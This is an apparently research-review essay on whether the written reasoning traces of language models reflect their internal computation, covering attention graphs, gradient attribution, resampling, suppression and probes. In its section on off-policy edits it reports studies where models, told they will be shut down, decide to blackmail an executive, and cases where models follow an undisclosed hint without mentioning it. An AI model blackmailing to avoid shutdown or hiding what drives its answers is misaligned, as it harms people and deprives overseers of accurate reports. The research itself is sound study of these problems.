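Suppose two tokens attend to the question, A in the successful solution and D in a dead end. A gives the question a weight of 0.4 and D gives it 0.6, while the answer gives A a weight of 0.5 and D a weight of 0.1. If h is 1 at the answer, it is 0.5 for A and 0.1 for D. If we ignore any direct link between the question and the answer, the question has h = (0.4 × 0.5) + (0.6 × 0.1) = 0.26. Of the question's influence, 0.20/0.26, or 77%, passes through A, even though D attends to the question more strongly.

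To test these values, Dong and colleagues blocked attention to 20% of the tokens in Qwen3-4B-Base's solutions to school-level word problems and had the model continue. The answer changed in 45.9% of cases when they blocked the tokens with the most flow, 29.5% when they chose tokens at random, and 14.9% when they blocked those with the least flow. The graph therefore helps identify which tokens matter, even though it averages over heads.

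Its main nodes, however, are often punctuation marks, line breaks, operators and repeated variable names. Dong and colleagues suggest that these tokens gather information from the preceding text and pass it on. This could make them important to the computation, but punctuation marks do not correspond to goals or subgoals. Blocking punctuation may also disrupt the model in ways that have little to do with reasoning. Comparing the effect with that of blocking punctuation marks that carry less flow would help test this.

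Attention may also reflect a tree's structure more clearly in models trained specifically on tree tasks. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (2024) describes a small model, trained only on symbolic trees, whose attention heads move up the tree one level per layer.

### Graphs built from gradients

Gradients offer a way to measure influence without choosing heads or layers. A gradient measures how much an output would change if someone slightly changed an input. Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, calculate the influence of step a on a later step b as

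influence(a, b) = size of the gradient of [sum of the probabilities of the tokens in b] with respect to the numbers that represent the tokens in a

This covers every head and layer at once, including the parts of the network that process each token separately after attention, and effects that pass through the internal states of the tokens in between.

Nikankin and colleagues then do something close to what the British Columbia students planned. They start from the last step needed for the answer, add the earlier steps with enough influence on it, and do the same for each step they add. They use the result to choose which steps to keep, not to measure the depth or branching of a tree. Next, they try deleting the remaining steps one at a time, starting with the least influential. They keep a deletion only if the model still gets the right answer in at least four of five attempts and the shortened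 trace is still one the model could plausibly write.

Across five open-weight reasoning models and two sets of mathematics problems, the gradient method left between 18.0% and 30.8% of the steps, while deleting steps in random order left between 21.8% and 33.4%. The gradient method did better in nine of the ten comparisons, but by only 1.7 to 4.0 percentage points. Gradients therefore provide some information about which steps matter, but most of the shortening is possible without them.

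The formula can also understate a link when the model gives a token a probability near 1. The gradient of a token's probability p with respect to that token's score is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but about 0.001 when p is 0.999. If a model copies the number 36 from an earlier step with near certainty, that step may be essential, but a slight change to it would barely alter the probability, so the link would look weak. Deleting the step would be a better test in this case.

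*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) studies how influence passes from the prompt through the generated text. Its framework, CAGE, can take its initial influence scores from gradients, attention weights or the effects of altering the input. It sets negative scores to zero and scales the rest so that the links into each generated token sum to 1.

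Suppose the first generated sentence gets 0.8 of its influence from fact P in the prompt and 0.2 from fact Q. The next sentence gets 0.7 from the first sentence, 0.1 directly from P and 0.2 directly from Q. Q looks twice as important as P to this second sentence if we count only direct influence. Adding the path through the first sentence gives P a total of 0.1 + (0.7 × 0.8) = 0.66 and Q a total of 0.2 + (0.7 × 0.2) = 0.34.

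Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and report average improvements of up to 40% over methods that count only direct influence. The tests mainly concern which parts of the prompt matter, so they don't establish that each link between two generated sentences is right. CAGE also sets negative influences to zero, which discards cases where one step makes another less likely, as when "No, that's wrong" leads a model to abandon a result. Walker and Ewetz describe the graph as an abstraction, not a direct account of the model's internal computation.

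*Info Lens*, an online toolbox that graphs how each generated token depends on earlier text, provides an even more preliminary example. In a demonstration with Qwen3-1.7B, it uses simple gradients and removes weak links to show how the model finds the capital of the state containing Dallas. The result looks like a tidy reasoning path, but removing weak links makes almost any graph look tidier. The question also takes only two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, so it doesn't test for deep structure.

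*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) uses the term "attribution graph" differently, for a graph of the computation inside one step. The graph's nodes include internal features of the network, so a deep graph would not mean that the trace is deep.

A fair test of any of these methods would use long traces with known dependencies. The synthetic logic problems in *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* could provide them, because their proofs list the premises of every step. A researcher could have a reasoning model write such proofs, build one graph from gradients and one from each attention head, and compare the arrows and longest paths with those of the proof. Including proofs with several nodes at the same height would show whether a method can recover a branching tree or only put the steps in order.

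## Do the links found by intervention match the links in the text?

Besides reading attention weights and gradients, researchers can intervene by replacing or hiding a step in a trace, then observe what the model does next. If the links they find this way match the links in the text, the written reasoning is a good guide to the computation behind it.

### Why an attention weight does not prove influence

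An attention weight is only one factor in how much a token contributes to a head's output. The head multiplies the weight by the token's value vector, which holds the information the head takes from that token and can be large or small. Suppose a head gives token A a weight of 0.6 and token B a weight of 0.1. If A's value vector has a magnitude of 0.1 and B's has a magnitude of 5, the magnitude of A's contribution is 0.06 and that of B's is 0.5. Later layers may also not use the head's output, or another head may supply the same information.

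Attention and influence are only loosely related. Bogdan and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.19 between the attention a sentence gets from receiver heads and the effect of hiding that sentence from later text. For example, sentences that check earlier work are among those that receiver heads attend to most, but they affect the final answer less than sentences that state plans or express doubt.

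### Replacing a sentence

The simplest way to test how a sentence affects the answer is to stop the model after that sentence and prompt it for a final answer. Bogdan and colleagues did this 100 times per sentence and found that calculations changed the answers most. But this test undervalues plans, because a plan to calculate something can't improve the answer until the model has done the calculation.

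Resampling avoids this problem by letting the model finish its reasoning. For a sentence S, Bogdan and colleagues generate 100 continuations that start just after S and 100 that start just before it, so that the model writes a new sentence in place of S. The comparison reveals little if the new sentence means the same as S, so they keep only replacements with a different meaning. To compare meanings, they convert each sentence into a vector of numbers, called an embedding, and measure how closely the two vectors point in the same direction. A replacement counts as different if it scores below 0.8, the median in their data.

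They then compare the final answers using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

importance(S) = sum over answers a of P(a) × log[P(a)/Q(a)]

P(a) is the share of continuations without S that end in answer a, and Q(a) is the share with S. Suppose the model gives the right answer 30% of the time without S and 80% of the time with it, and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. The importance of S is then 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.2), or about 0.58. The importance would be 0 if S made no difference. A sentence that misleads the model can score as highly as one that helps it.

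Plans and doubts had higher importance scores than recalled facts and calculations in both R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The choice of problems affects the size of these scores. Bogdan and colleagues used problems that the Qwen model solves 25% to 75% of the time. On a problem that it always solves, every sentence would score 0, even those the solution needs.

The filter also works less well for calculations. When the model rewrites a calculation, it usually produces much the same sentence, so few replacements pass the filter. Bogdan and colleagues warn that scores become unreliable with fewer than about ten such replacements. The embeddings of "3 × 12 = 36" and "3 × 12 = 38" may also be nearly identical, although the difference matters a lot to the next step.

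A similar method measures the effect of S on a later sentence F:

effect of S on F = (share of continuations with S that contain a sentence like F) − (share of continuations without S that do)

In one trace, the problem is to find how many more 4s than 8s appear in the page numbers of a 488-page book. The sentence "Wait, that seems quite a large difference" raised the chance of each of five later sentences, mostly checks, by 0.25 to 0.32. But a sentence that added up all the 4s lowered the chance of a later recount by 0.22.

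These effects do not show which goals contain others. In the same trace, a plan to count the 4s in the units place raised the chance of the sentence "Starting with the 4's" by 0.39. Judging by its wording, that sentence is broader than the plan, since it covers the 4s in every place, but Bogdan and colleagues describe it as a subordinate planning step that the plan triggered.

### Hiding a sentence

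Resampling measures a sentence's total effect, whereas attention suppression is meant to isolate its direct effect. To suppress attention, Bogdan and colleagues leave the trace unchanged but block attention to one sentence in every head and layer. They then compare the model's predictions for each later token with its usual predictions, again using KL divergence. The score for a later sentence is the average of its tokens' log divergences, which keeps one token with a very large divergence from dominating.

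The egg problem shows the difference between total and direct effects. Suppose resampling replaces "3 × 12 = 36" with "3 × 12 = 30". The addition becomes 30 + 20 = 50 and the subtraction becomes 50 − 5 = 45, so the first step has a total effect on both. If the first step is suppressed instead, the addition still reads 36 + 20 = 56. The model can predict 56 − 5 = 51 from that line without the first step, so the first step should have a strong link to the addition but not to the subtraction. This matches the arrows in the dependency graph.

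However, suppression also captures some indirect effects. The sentences in between keep their wording, but the model processes them without access to the suppressed sentence. This changes their internal states, which later sentences use. Blocking attention to the suppressed sentence only from the later sentence being tested would remove these indirect effects.

### The base-16 trace

Bogdan and colleagues apply both methods to the trace about the number 66666 in base 16. The model first reasons that each of the five digits corresponds to four binary digits, or bits, which gives 5 × 4 = 20. This is wrong because the leading 6 is 110 in binary, which has only three bits. The correct answer is 3 + (4 × 4) = 19.

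Resampling places the turning point at sentence 13, in which the model proposes converting the number to decimal. The share of continuations that reach 19 falls steadily over sentences 6 to 12, while the model settles on 20 and begins to doubt it, and then rises sharply at sentence 13. Bogdan and colleagues list five sentences that the model wrote when they resampled sentence 13. Two proposed converting the number to decimal, or converting it step by step, and led to the right answer. The other three led to a wrong answer. One of these began converting the digits directly to binary, writing the first 6 as 0110.

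In the original trace, the conversion gives 419,430. This lies between 2¹⁸ (262,144) and 2¹⁹ (524,288), so the number has 19 bits. Suppression shows strong links between distant sentences where the model tries to reconcile this result with 20 bits.

| Link | Earlier sentence | Later sentence | Link span |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12→43 | Doubts the answer of 20 and suggests checking for a leading zero | States that the answer is now 19 | 31 |
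| 43→65 | States that the answer is now 19 | Asks why the two answers differ | 22 |
| 12→66 | Doubts the answer of 20 and suggests checking for a leading zero | Suggests that leading zeros do not count | 54 |
| 32→46 | Finishes the conversion and gets 419,430 | Decides to check the calculations | 14 |
| 32→59 | Finishes the conversion and gets 419,430 | Says that the repeated conversion seems correct | 27 |

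Bogdan and colleagues interpret the first three links as a pattern of self-correction, in which two conclusions conflict and a search for an explanation follows. The last two links belong to a check within that process. But the conflict continues after the explanation in sentence 66. In sentence 68 the model again writes that five digits make 20 bits, and sentence 71 is a question about which answer is correct.

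The trace appears to have at least two levels of nesting, because the model checks the decimal conversion as part of deciding between 20 and 19. Each multiplication in the check could count as a third level, because the model repeats the conversion one power of 16 at a time.

The suppression links alone do not establish even two levels. They form two groups, one containing sentences 12, 43, 65 and 66 and the other containing 32, 46 and 59. No link joins the groups, so only the wording shows that the check serves the larger goal. The longest path, 12→43→65, has two links. These five links are only some of the local peaks among the roughly 2,700 pairs formed by the trace's first 74 sentences. A full graph could be deeper, but its depth would depend on how strong a link must be to count.

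Some of the links would also be odd in a premise graph. The result in sentence 43 follows from the calculation in sentences 34 to 41, not from the doubt in sentence 12. The link 12→66 may partly reflect repeated words, since both sentences mention leading zeros. Hiding the first mention could make the second harder to predict even if the model did not use the first in its reasoning.

### How far the two methods agree

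Resampling doesn't require the model to process a text with a hidden sentence, so finding the same links with both methods would make the suppression results more convincing. Bogdan and colleagues compared the two sets of scores in each of their 20 traces using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two methods rank all the pairs in the same order and 0 when their rankings are unrelated. The correlation was positive in 19 traces and averaged 0.20 (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.27). For pairs fewer than five sentences apart, it averaged 0.34 (0.27 to 0.40).

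Bogdan and colleagues consider these correlations substantial, given that the methods measure partly different effects and resampling is noisy. The higher correlation for nearby sentences fits this explanation, since fewer indirect effects contribute to the total effect over a short distance. The methods also treat negative effects differently. A sentence that makes a later one less likely has a negative resampling score, but its suppression score can still be high, because KL divergence does not indicate the direction of a change.

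Even so, 0.20 is too low to treat the two methods as interchangeable. Part of the correlation could also come from distance. If both kinds of score fall as sentences get further apart, they will correlate even if they rank equally distant sentences differently. Calculating the correlation separately for each distance would show how much agreement remains.

### Suppression compared with the annotated graph

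Lee and colleagues tested whether suppression scores could predict the arrows in their ReasoningFlow graphs. They calculated the scores for traces from QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the AIME and GPQA questions, and predicted an arrow wherever the score was above a cut-off. Lowering the cut-off finds more of the annotated arrows but adds more false ones, so they measured precision and recall at a range of cut-offs.

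Lee and colleagues also predicted arrows without using the model, by linking each step to the one, two, three or more steps just before it. Suppression scores predicted arrows better than random guesses but not significantly better than this rule. This was true for both models and both sets of questions. They conclude that distance between steps is the main reason the scores predict any arrows, and that the causal links do not reflect the structure of the text.

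Several explanations are possible, and more than one could be right. The simplest is that the suppression scores depend mostly on distance. A model needs the last few words to predict the next one, so hiding a recent sentence disrupts its predictions whether or not that sentence is a premise. Annotated arrows are also mostly short, and the annotating model's instructions included this expectation. It is therefore hard to predict the arrows better than by choosing the nearest steps.

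Suppression scores may still contain information besides distance, even if they only match the nearest-step rule. The two methods could make the same number of errors but find different arrows, in which case combining them would predict the arrows better than either one alone. A researcher could also compare only pairs of steps that are the same distance apart, such as ten steps, and check whether those with an annotated arrow have higher suppression scores. Another test would reorder the steps of a solution while keeping each step after its premises. The logic would stay the same, so if moving a premise further away greatly weakened its link, distance would be affecting the score.

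Suppression also gives the model an input unlike any it saw in training, where no sentence is present but unreadable. The gap itself may therefore change the model's predictions, a limitation Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge. Hiding sentences that contribute nothing to later steps, such as "Hmm, let's see", would show how large this disruption is. If hiding them has nearly as much effect as hiding premises of similar length and distance from the later steps, the scores mostly measure disruption.

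Machine annotation of arrows is far from perfect, so errors in the annotated graphs could hide a real match. Lee and colleagues checked this by examining 30 links that had no annotated arrow but had suppression scores in the top 0.01%, which is equivalent to about ten pairs in a trace of 455 steps. Only 23.3% were annotation errors. In the other 76.7%, the text either did not connect the two steps or connected them only through other steps.

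This check makes it unlikely that annotation errors explain the whole mismatch, but it has gaps. With only 30 links, the true share of errors could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 41%. The larger group mixes unrelated pairs with indirectly connected ones, and an indirect connection is a much milder disagreement. The check also left out annotated arrows with low suppression scores. A more direct test would use the 31 hand-annotated traces. QwQ-32B-Preview generated them and its weights are public, so researchers could calculate suppression scores for the same model and text.

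The remaining explanation is that the computation differs from the text. A model might recompute an easy result instead of looking it up, or settle on a step before writing the reasons for it. But some differences could arise simply because traces repeat results. In the base-16 trace, the model writes 419,430 in sentence 32 and again in sentence 33. If a researcher hides sentence 32, the model can still read the number in sentence 33, so the link from sentence 32 to a later use of the number may look weak. Under ReasoningFlow's rules, the arrow starts at the original result, not the repetition. Suppression and annotation could then give different links even if the model uses the result as the text suggests.

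Hiding every copy of a result at once would distinguish these cases. If a later step becomes much harder to predict only when all the copies are hidden, the model was reading the result from whichever copy remained. If the step is still easy to predict even then, the model probably recomputed the result or did not need it.

### Edits the model would not have written

A researcher can also rewrite a step instead of hiding it, but the source of the new text matters. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) call an edit "on-policy" if the model could plausibly have written it at that point, and "off-policy" if not. They tested both kinds in invented scenarios about decisions. In one, a model working as an email assistant learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Reasoning models sometimes decide to blackmail him.

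Macar and colleagues inserted sentences that might discourage this, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. They wrote the off-policy sentences by hand or took them from another model's traces or other traces by the same model. To get on-policy sentences, they had the model write many next sentences at the chosen point and kept those with the intended meaning. The table shows how often an insertion had no effect on the text immediately after it, and how often it changed the model's plan. In the remaining cases, the model acknowledged the sentence but kept its plan.

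| Source of the inserted sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: plan changed | Whistleblowing: no effect | Whistleblowing: plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 24.5% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 78.5% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 25.7% | 70.5% |
| Same model, another trace | 27.6% | 62.0% | 17.8% | 77.8% |
| Same model, same point | 11.4% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 87.4% |

The differences in the final decision were larger. Off-policy sentences mostly barely changed the rates of blackmail and whistleblowing, while some kinds of on-policy sentence reduced them by up to 100%. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2026) explain in their ICLR slides for *Thought Branches* that unfamiliar text triggers error correction, so the model ignores or overwrites it. A researcher who used only handwritten edits might therefore conclude that a step has little influence when the model has just discarded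 the edit.

Part of the difference between handwritten and on-policy sentences may come from how well they fit the context. A handwritten "Actually, I'm not sure about this" could refer to anything, while a sentence written for that point in the trace can raise doubt about the current plan. Comparing handwritten and on-policy sentences that are equally specific would separate the effect of relevance from the effect of familiarity.

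This result supports the precaution Nikankin and colleagues took of accepting only shortened traces that the model could plausibly have written when they deleted steps. It doesn't show whether attention suppression also understates influence. A model can recover from a strange sentence as it continues writing, but suppression keeps the later text fixed, which prevents that recovery. The unnatural gap in attention could therefore make some links look stronger than they are.

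On-policy resampling can also understate a sentence's influence, because the model may write the removed idea a few sentences later. If the base-16 model left the decimal conversion out of sentence 13 but proposed it in sentence 16, ordinary resampling would still count the trace as one without the idea. Macar and colleagues therefore resample again from the point where the idea returns, and repeat this until it no longer appears. The number of rounds is the sentence's resilience. They then recalculate the sentence's importance using only the traces in which the idea never returns.

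This correction changed the results in the blackmail scenario. Under ordinary resampling, all types of sentence were about equally important. After the correction, sentences that formed a plan stood out, while statements about self-preservation had almost no effect, with KL divergences of about 0.001 to 0.003. The self-preservation statements were also the easiest to remove, disappearing after about one to four rounds. The sentence-to-sentence scores in the base-16 study do not include this correction, so they may miss links from ideas that the model tends to generate again after they are removed.

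In their slides, Macar and colleagues conclude that resampling and attention-based methods converge on the same sentences, and that traces have a hierarchical structure that researchers can map. The first claim seems too strong, since the average correlations between the methods are about 0.2. The second has better evidence, because plans influence much of what follows, but that evidence doesn't establish a hierarchy of many levels.

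Some influences never appear in the text. Macar and colleagues gave R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a wrong answer, and selected 40 traces in which the model chose that answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the question and had the model continue from different points in each trace. The more of the original trace they kept, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, so the hint had evidently affected many small choices, and no single sentence would account for its effect. A graph of the text would contain no arrow from the hint.

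### How much dependence the text accounts for

Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, estimate how much of a model's dependence on its earlier steps falls outside the graph of the text. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, first reads a response and lists the smallest set of earlier steps that would justify each step. Liu and colleagues then have the original model predict each token of a step in three conditions: with all the earlier steps available, with only the supporting steps, and with none. The question and the part of the step already written are always available. They calculate

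outside = KL(prediction with all earlier steps ‖ prediction with supporting steps only)

inside = KL(prediction with supporting steps only ‖ prediction with no earlier steps)

and add up each quantity over the whole response. The share outside the graph is outside/(outside + inside), which they call unfaithfulness.

Suppose the next token in the egg problem must be either 36 or 20. The model gives 36 a probability of 0.95 with all the earlier steps, 0.90 with only the supporting steps, and 0.50 with no earlier steps. The outside part is about 0.017 and the inside part is about 0.368, so about 4% of the dependence falls outside the graph.

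The table shows their results for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct. MATH and Omni-MATH-2 contain mathematics problems, and 2WikiMultiHopQA contains questions that require combining several facts. To test the measure, Liu and colleagues also gave the model either an outline of the solution or a statement that an expert agreed with its original answer, and told it not to mention this help.

| Questions | Whole response: no help | Whole response: secret outline | Final answer: no help | Final answer: secret endorsement |
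|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 17.7% | 18.9% | 3.1% | 5.0% |
| Omni-MATH-2 | 19.7% | 20.5% | 2.9% | 6.2% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 26.0% | 32.8% | 5.5% | 7.7% |

The measure rose where Liu and colleagues expected it to. An endorsed answer mainly affected the final answer, and an outline affected the whole response. However, the outline had only a small effect on mathematics. On Omni-MATH-2 the effect was 0.8 percentage points, and each average has a standard error of about 0.4 to 0.5 points, so the difference could be due to chance.

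By this measure, the text's graph accounts for roughly 74% to 82% of the dependence, which seems to conflict with the poor match that Lee and colleagues found. The difference may come partly from the kind of model studied. Liu and colleagues used instruction-following models whose responses averaged about 390 to 930 tokens on these questions and probably contained fewer repetitions and abandoned approaches than the traces of a reasoning model such as QwQ-32B.

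Their graphs may also be easier to extract because they have only one kind of arrow. When two other language models extracted graphs from the same MATH responses, the F1 scores between pairs of extractors ranged from 0.919 to 0.945, so the choice of extractor matters little. But the three models could share the same mistakes, and their agreement doesn't show that people would agree with them.

The two studies also differ in what they tested. Lee and colleagues tested whether the strength of each link reveals which steps are premises. Liu and colleagues kept all the supposed premises, removed the other steps, and measured how well the model could still predict the next step. The second test is easier to pass, because the supposed premises can preserve most of the model's predictions by supplying notation, variable names and recent wording, whether or not the model uses them as premises. Removing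 the other steps also leaves gaps in the text, which could inflate the outside share.

Liu and colleagues could also use the nearest-step comparison from Lee and colleagues, giving the model the same number of steps but choosing the most recent ones instead of the supporting ones. If the recent steps preserved the predictions equally well, the figure of 74% to 82% would mostly reflect how close the supporting steps are to the step being predicted. If the supporting steps did clearly better, especially when they were far back in the text, that would be good evidence that the model's computation follows the written structure.

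## How much of the hierarchy is held inside the network and not written down?

A model can compute a step without writing it down. If it answers the egg problem with only "51 whole eggs remain", the trace has one step and a path depth of 0. Unless the model guessed, the network still had to multiply, add and subtract, and that computation could have several levels. Some layers could find 3 × 12 and 2 × 10, later layers could add the products, and layers after those could subtract the broken eggs.

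To add two products, the network can compute both products in the same layers, at different tokens, but it can only add them in later layers. Extra levels in a calculation therefore usually take more layers, while extra branches don't have to. The text can also make a computation look deeper than it was, because a model may write out three lines of arithmetic after it has found the result internally.

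### Climbing a tree one level per layer

Researchers have traced this kind of hidden computation most completely in a very small model. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (2024), Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues trained a six-layer transformer with one attention head per layer to find paths in trees. The input listed the edges of a 16-node binary tree in shuffled order, followed by the goal, which was a leaf, and then the root. The model had to write only the path from the root to the goal. After training on 150,000 trees, it wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

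The hard part is choosing a branch at each fork. Suppose the correct path is 7→3→9→4, and the root, 7, has another child, 5. The edges at the root don't show whether to write 3 or 5. The model has to work backwards from the goal before it writes anything:

1. In layer 1, the attention head copies the upper node of each edge onto the token for the lower node, so the token for 4 in the edge 9→4 also holds 9. The head also copies the goal, 4, to the last token of the input, where the model makes its prediction.
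2. In layer 2, the head finds the edge that leads to 4 and copies 9 to the last token.
3. In layer 3, the head finds the edge that leads to 9 and copies 3 to the last token. Since 3 is a child of the root, the model writes 3.

Brinkmann and colleagues use the term "deduction heads" for heads that do this. Each layer after the first moves up one level, so a six-layer model can move up five levels.

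The researchers tested this account by replacing a head's output with its output on a different tree. Both trees had the same node at the height the head was supposed to have reached, so the swap should make no difference if the head passes on only that node. For paths of up to five edges, the model kept close to 100% of its performance. This is stronger evidence than an attention pattern, because the swap tests what information each head passes on.

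On longer paths, the model also climbs from other nodes in parallel. It stores these partial paths at tokens it no longer needs, such as commas, and joins them at the last token. When Brinkmann and colleagues replaced the contents of these tokens, the predictions did not change if the goal was up to four edges away and hardly changed at five, but changed significantly beyond that. As a fallback, the model also favours children that have children of their own, which improves its guesses but doesn't find the path.

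The detailed analysis covers only inputs that list the edges from the leaves up to the root, and the study examines only one tiny model. Large language models may solve such problems differently.

### When the layers run out

A transformer can in principle move up more than one level of a hierarchy per layer. In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, Ma and Sojoudi (2026) prove that the number of steps a transformer can search ahead can double with each added layer. In their construction, the model first records which nodes each node can reach in one step. The next layer looks up the records of those nodes to find what is reachable in two steps, and later layers extend this to four, eight and so on. With k ≥ 3 layers, the model can check whether the goal is within 1 + 2ᵏ⁻³ steps.

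| Layers | Reach at one level per layer | Reach with doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 6 | 5 | 9 |
| 10 | 9 | 129 |

The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but it doesn't show that training would find them. The construction also lets tokens attend to later tokens, which language models can't do. Doubling works only because short paths can be joined into longer ones, and some calculations have no such shortcut because each operation needs the exact result of the one before.

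Some problems are too deep for a model's fixed number of layers, so it has to use the trace as working memory. Dutta and colleagues prove that two layers are enough to search a tree of any size if the model writes out every move. Their construction uses depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end and then backs up to the nearest fork with an untried branch. The first layer checks whether the current node has an unvisited neighbour, and the second moves there if it does or returns to the parent if it doesn't.

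The search goes down and back up each of the n − 1 edges in a tree with n nodes, so it takes 2(n − 1) steps, or 30 for a 16-node tree. With four layers and one more step, the model can also compute the tree's Strahler number. A larger tree needs a longer trace but no more layers.

In this construction, each step is a list of numbers that can also record which nodes the search has visited, but a language model passes on only the token it writes. Ma and Sojoudi show that two layers are still enough when each step is a single token naming a node. One head raises the scores of the current node's children and cancels the scores of those already in the trace. Another gives the parent a lower score, so the model backs up only when no unvisited child remains. When they simulated training the second layer with the first fixed, the model eventually chose a valid move in all 64,325 test positions from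 random 16-node graphs.

Writing out steps can even replace computing them across layers. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) studies one-layer transformers on a version of the path-finding task. These models first write the path from the goal up to the root and then write it in reverse, so their text contains the backward search that the six-layer model does internally.

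These results are about small or idealized transformers. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of such proofs, calls relating them to real trained models a central challenge. The results still show how a model could search internally and write only "3, 9, 4", which supports Luo and colleagues' warning about reading too much into small search trees.

### How a probe reads depth and distance

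Nobody can yet take a large reasoning model apart as completely as the six-layer one, so researchers use probes. MechanisticProbe reads attention weights, but the probes in this section read activations, the lists of numbers that a layer produces for each token. Let x(u) be the activations for step u, usually averaged over its tokens. A depth probe learns a list of weights w such that

depth(u) ≈ w · x(u)

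A distance probe learns a matrix B that maps the activations, which may contain thousands of numbers, to a point with only a few coordinates. It then measures the straight-line distance between two points:

distance(u, v) ≈ ‖B x(u) − B x(v)‖

Training adjusts B until these distances are as close as possible to the number of arrows between the steps. In the egg problem, B might place step (1) at (0, 0), step (3) at (1, 0) and step (4) at (2, 0), which gives the right distances between those three. But step (2) would then have to be 1 away from step (3) and 2 away from both of the others, and no such point exists. Even if a model represented the tree perfectly, this kind of probe could only approximate the tree's distances.

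Like MechanisticProbe's classifier, both probes are deliberately simple, so they are unlikely to work out the structure for themselves.

### Reading a proof's structure before the model writes it

In *LLMs Think with DAGs*, Zhong and colleagues used probes to test whether models represent the structure of a proof that they have not written. Most of their tests use logic problems from ProofWriter. In one problem, the facts and rules imply, one after another, that Fiona is cold, green, young, smart, red and nice. The last conclusion requires her to be both green and red, so the graph of the proof has an arrow to "nice" from "green" as well as from "red".

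For each statement in a proof, they gave the model the problem and that one statement, then read the model's activations for that statement. For example, the model might see the facts, the rules and "Fiona is smart", and the probe had to place the statement at depth 3, counting up from the facts. Because they left out the other steps of the proof, the probe couldn't get the order from a written solution. They also trained a distance probe, using a slightly different formula, and a probe that predicts whether an arrow joins two statements.

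In Qwen3-14B, which has 40 layers, all three probes improved through the early layers, did best around layer 25 and then declined slightly. Statements close to the facts were easiest to place using earlier layers, and statements close to the conclusion using later ones. Arrows between neighbouring levels also became readable in earlier layers than arrows that skip levels. A network that worked through the proof level by level would produce this order, although the probes don't show that the layers make the deductions. The probes also did best in the middle layers of other models, including R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and of Qwen3-14B on school-level word problems.

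Three controls did much worse. The probes recovered only a little of the structure when the model's input was a statement without the rest of the problem. Replacing the activations with word counts did even worse, and shuffling the correct labels reduced the scores nearly to chance. The probes therefore depend on how the model relates each statement to the problem. Some of that relation may be simple, because the starting facts appear word for word in the problem and an attention head that detects repeated text could separate them from the conclusions.

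The results are also more informative about depth than about branching. The test set has 6,026 pairs of statements one level apart, and 4,816, 3,575, 2,342 and 1,145 pairs that are two, three, four and five levels apart. These counts are close to the 5:4:3:2:1 ratio that graphs with one statement at each of six levels would give. The pairs include 5,425 arrows between neighbouring levels and 1,173 longer ones. The typical graph must therefore look much like the Fiona proof, a chain of six statements with about one arrow that skips ahead.

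These graphs are close to chains, so a probe could find most arrows from depth alone, as it could in the MechanisticProbe tests. Predicting an arrow whenever two statements are one level apart would give an F1 score of 0.86 on these pairs. Zhong and colleagues conclude that reasoning in language models is "not purely sequential", but these graphs are a weak test of that claim.

They also ran the probes while models wrote their traces and used the predictions to reconstruct each graph. The reconstructions stayed poor for Qwen3-0.6B and improved only modestly for Qwen3-1.7B. Those for the 4-, 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions started out better and kept improving. For a 4-billion-parameter version trained to write long traces, the reconstructions improved well before the model's answers did. The reconstructions for its base model barely changed.

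Part of the structure can therefore be read from the activations before the model writes anything, and more can be read as it writes. Once the trace states that Fiona is green and therefore young, the increase may come from that text rather than from hidden reasoning.

### Probing models as they walk through trees

In *H-Probes*, Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026) asked models for the shortest route between two nodes in a small binary tree. Half of the 1,000 tasks also included a third node to visit afterwards. The prompt contained a drawing of the tree, which had three or seven randomly numbered nodes. The researchers took the activations for the nodes in the final answer, reduced them to the ten directions in which they varied most, and then applied the probes.

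The table gives results from each probe's best layer. Distance error is the mean squared error, so 0.40 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.6 edges.

| Model | Fully correct answers | Distance error | Correlation with true depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 22.7% | 1.23 | 0.39 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 70.5% | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 88.5% | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Qwen1.5-14B-Chat | 17.9% | 1.25 | 0.34 |

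Distance was easier to read in models that solved more of the tasks and, within each model, when the answer was right. Dawes and colleagues then tested probes trained on these trees on trees three or four levels deep. For correct answers, predicted distances still correlated strongly with the true ones, but the correlation for depth was only about 0.2 to 0.3. They suggest that a model can infer distance from how nearby nodes relate to each other, while depth requires it to keep track of the root.

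A token's position in the answer could explain much of this. On a shortest path, the distance between two nodes equals the number of places between them in the answer. In the path 5→2→7→3, the first and last nodes are three edges apart and three places apart. A probe that detected only position would get every such distance right. It would do worse on wrong answers, where consecutive nodes may not be neighbours in the tree, and it would reveal little about depth. Dawes and colleagues used shuffled labels as a control, but this doesn't rule out the explanation, because shuffling also removes the link between position and distance.

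Tasks with a third node can separate tree distance from the gap in position, because the route may double back. Dawes and colleagues show several such routes in which the activations seem to follow the tree, but they chose these examples for their quality. Testing the probe only on pairs where the two measures differ would give a clearer answer.

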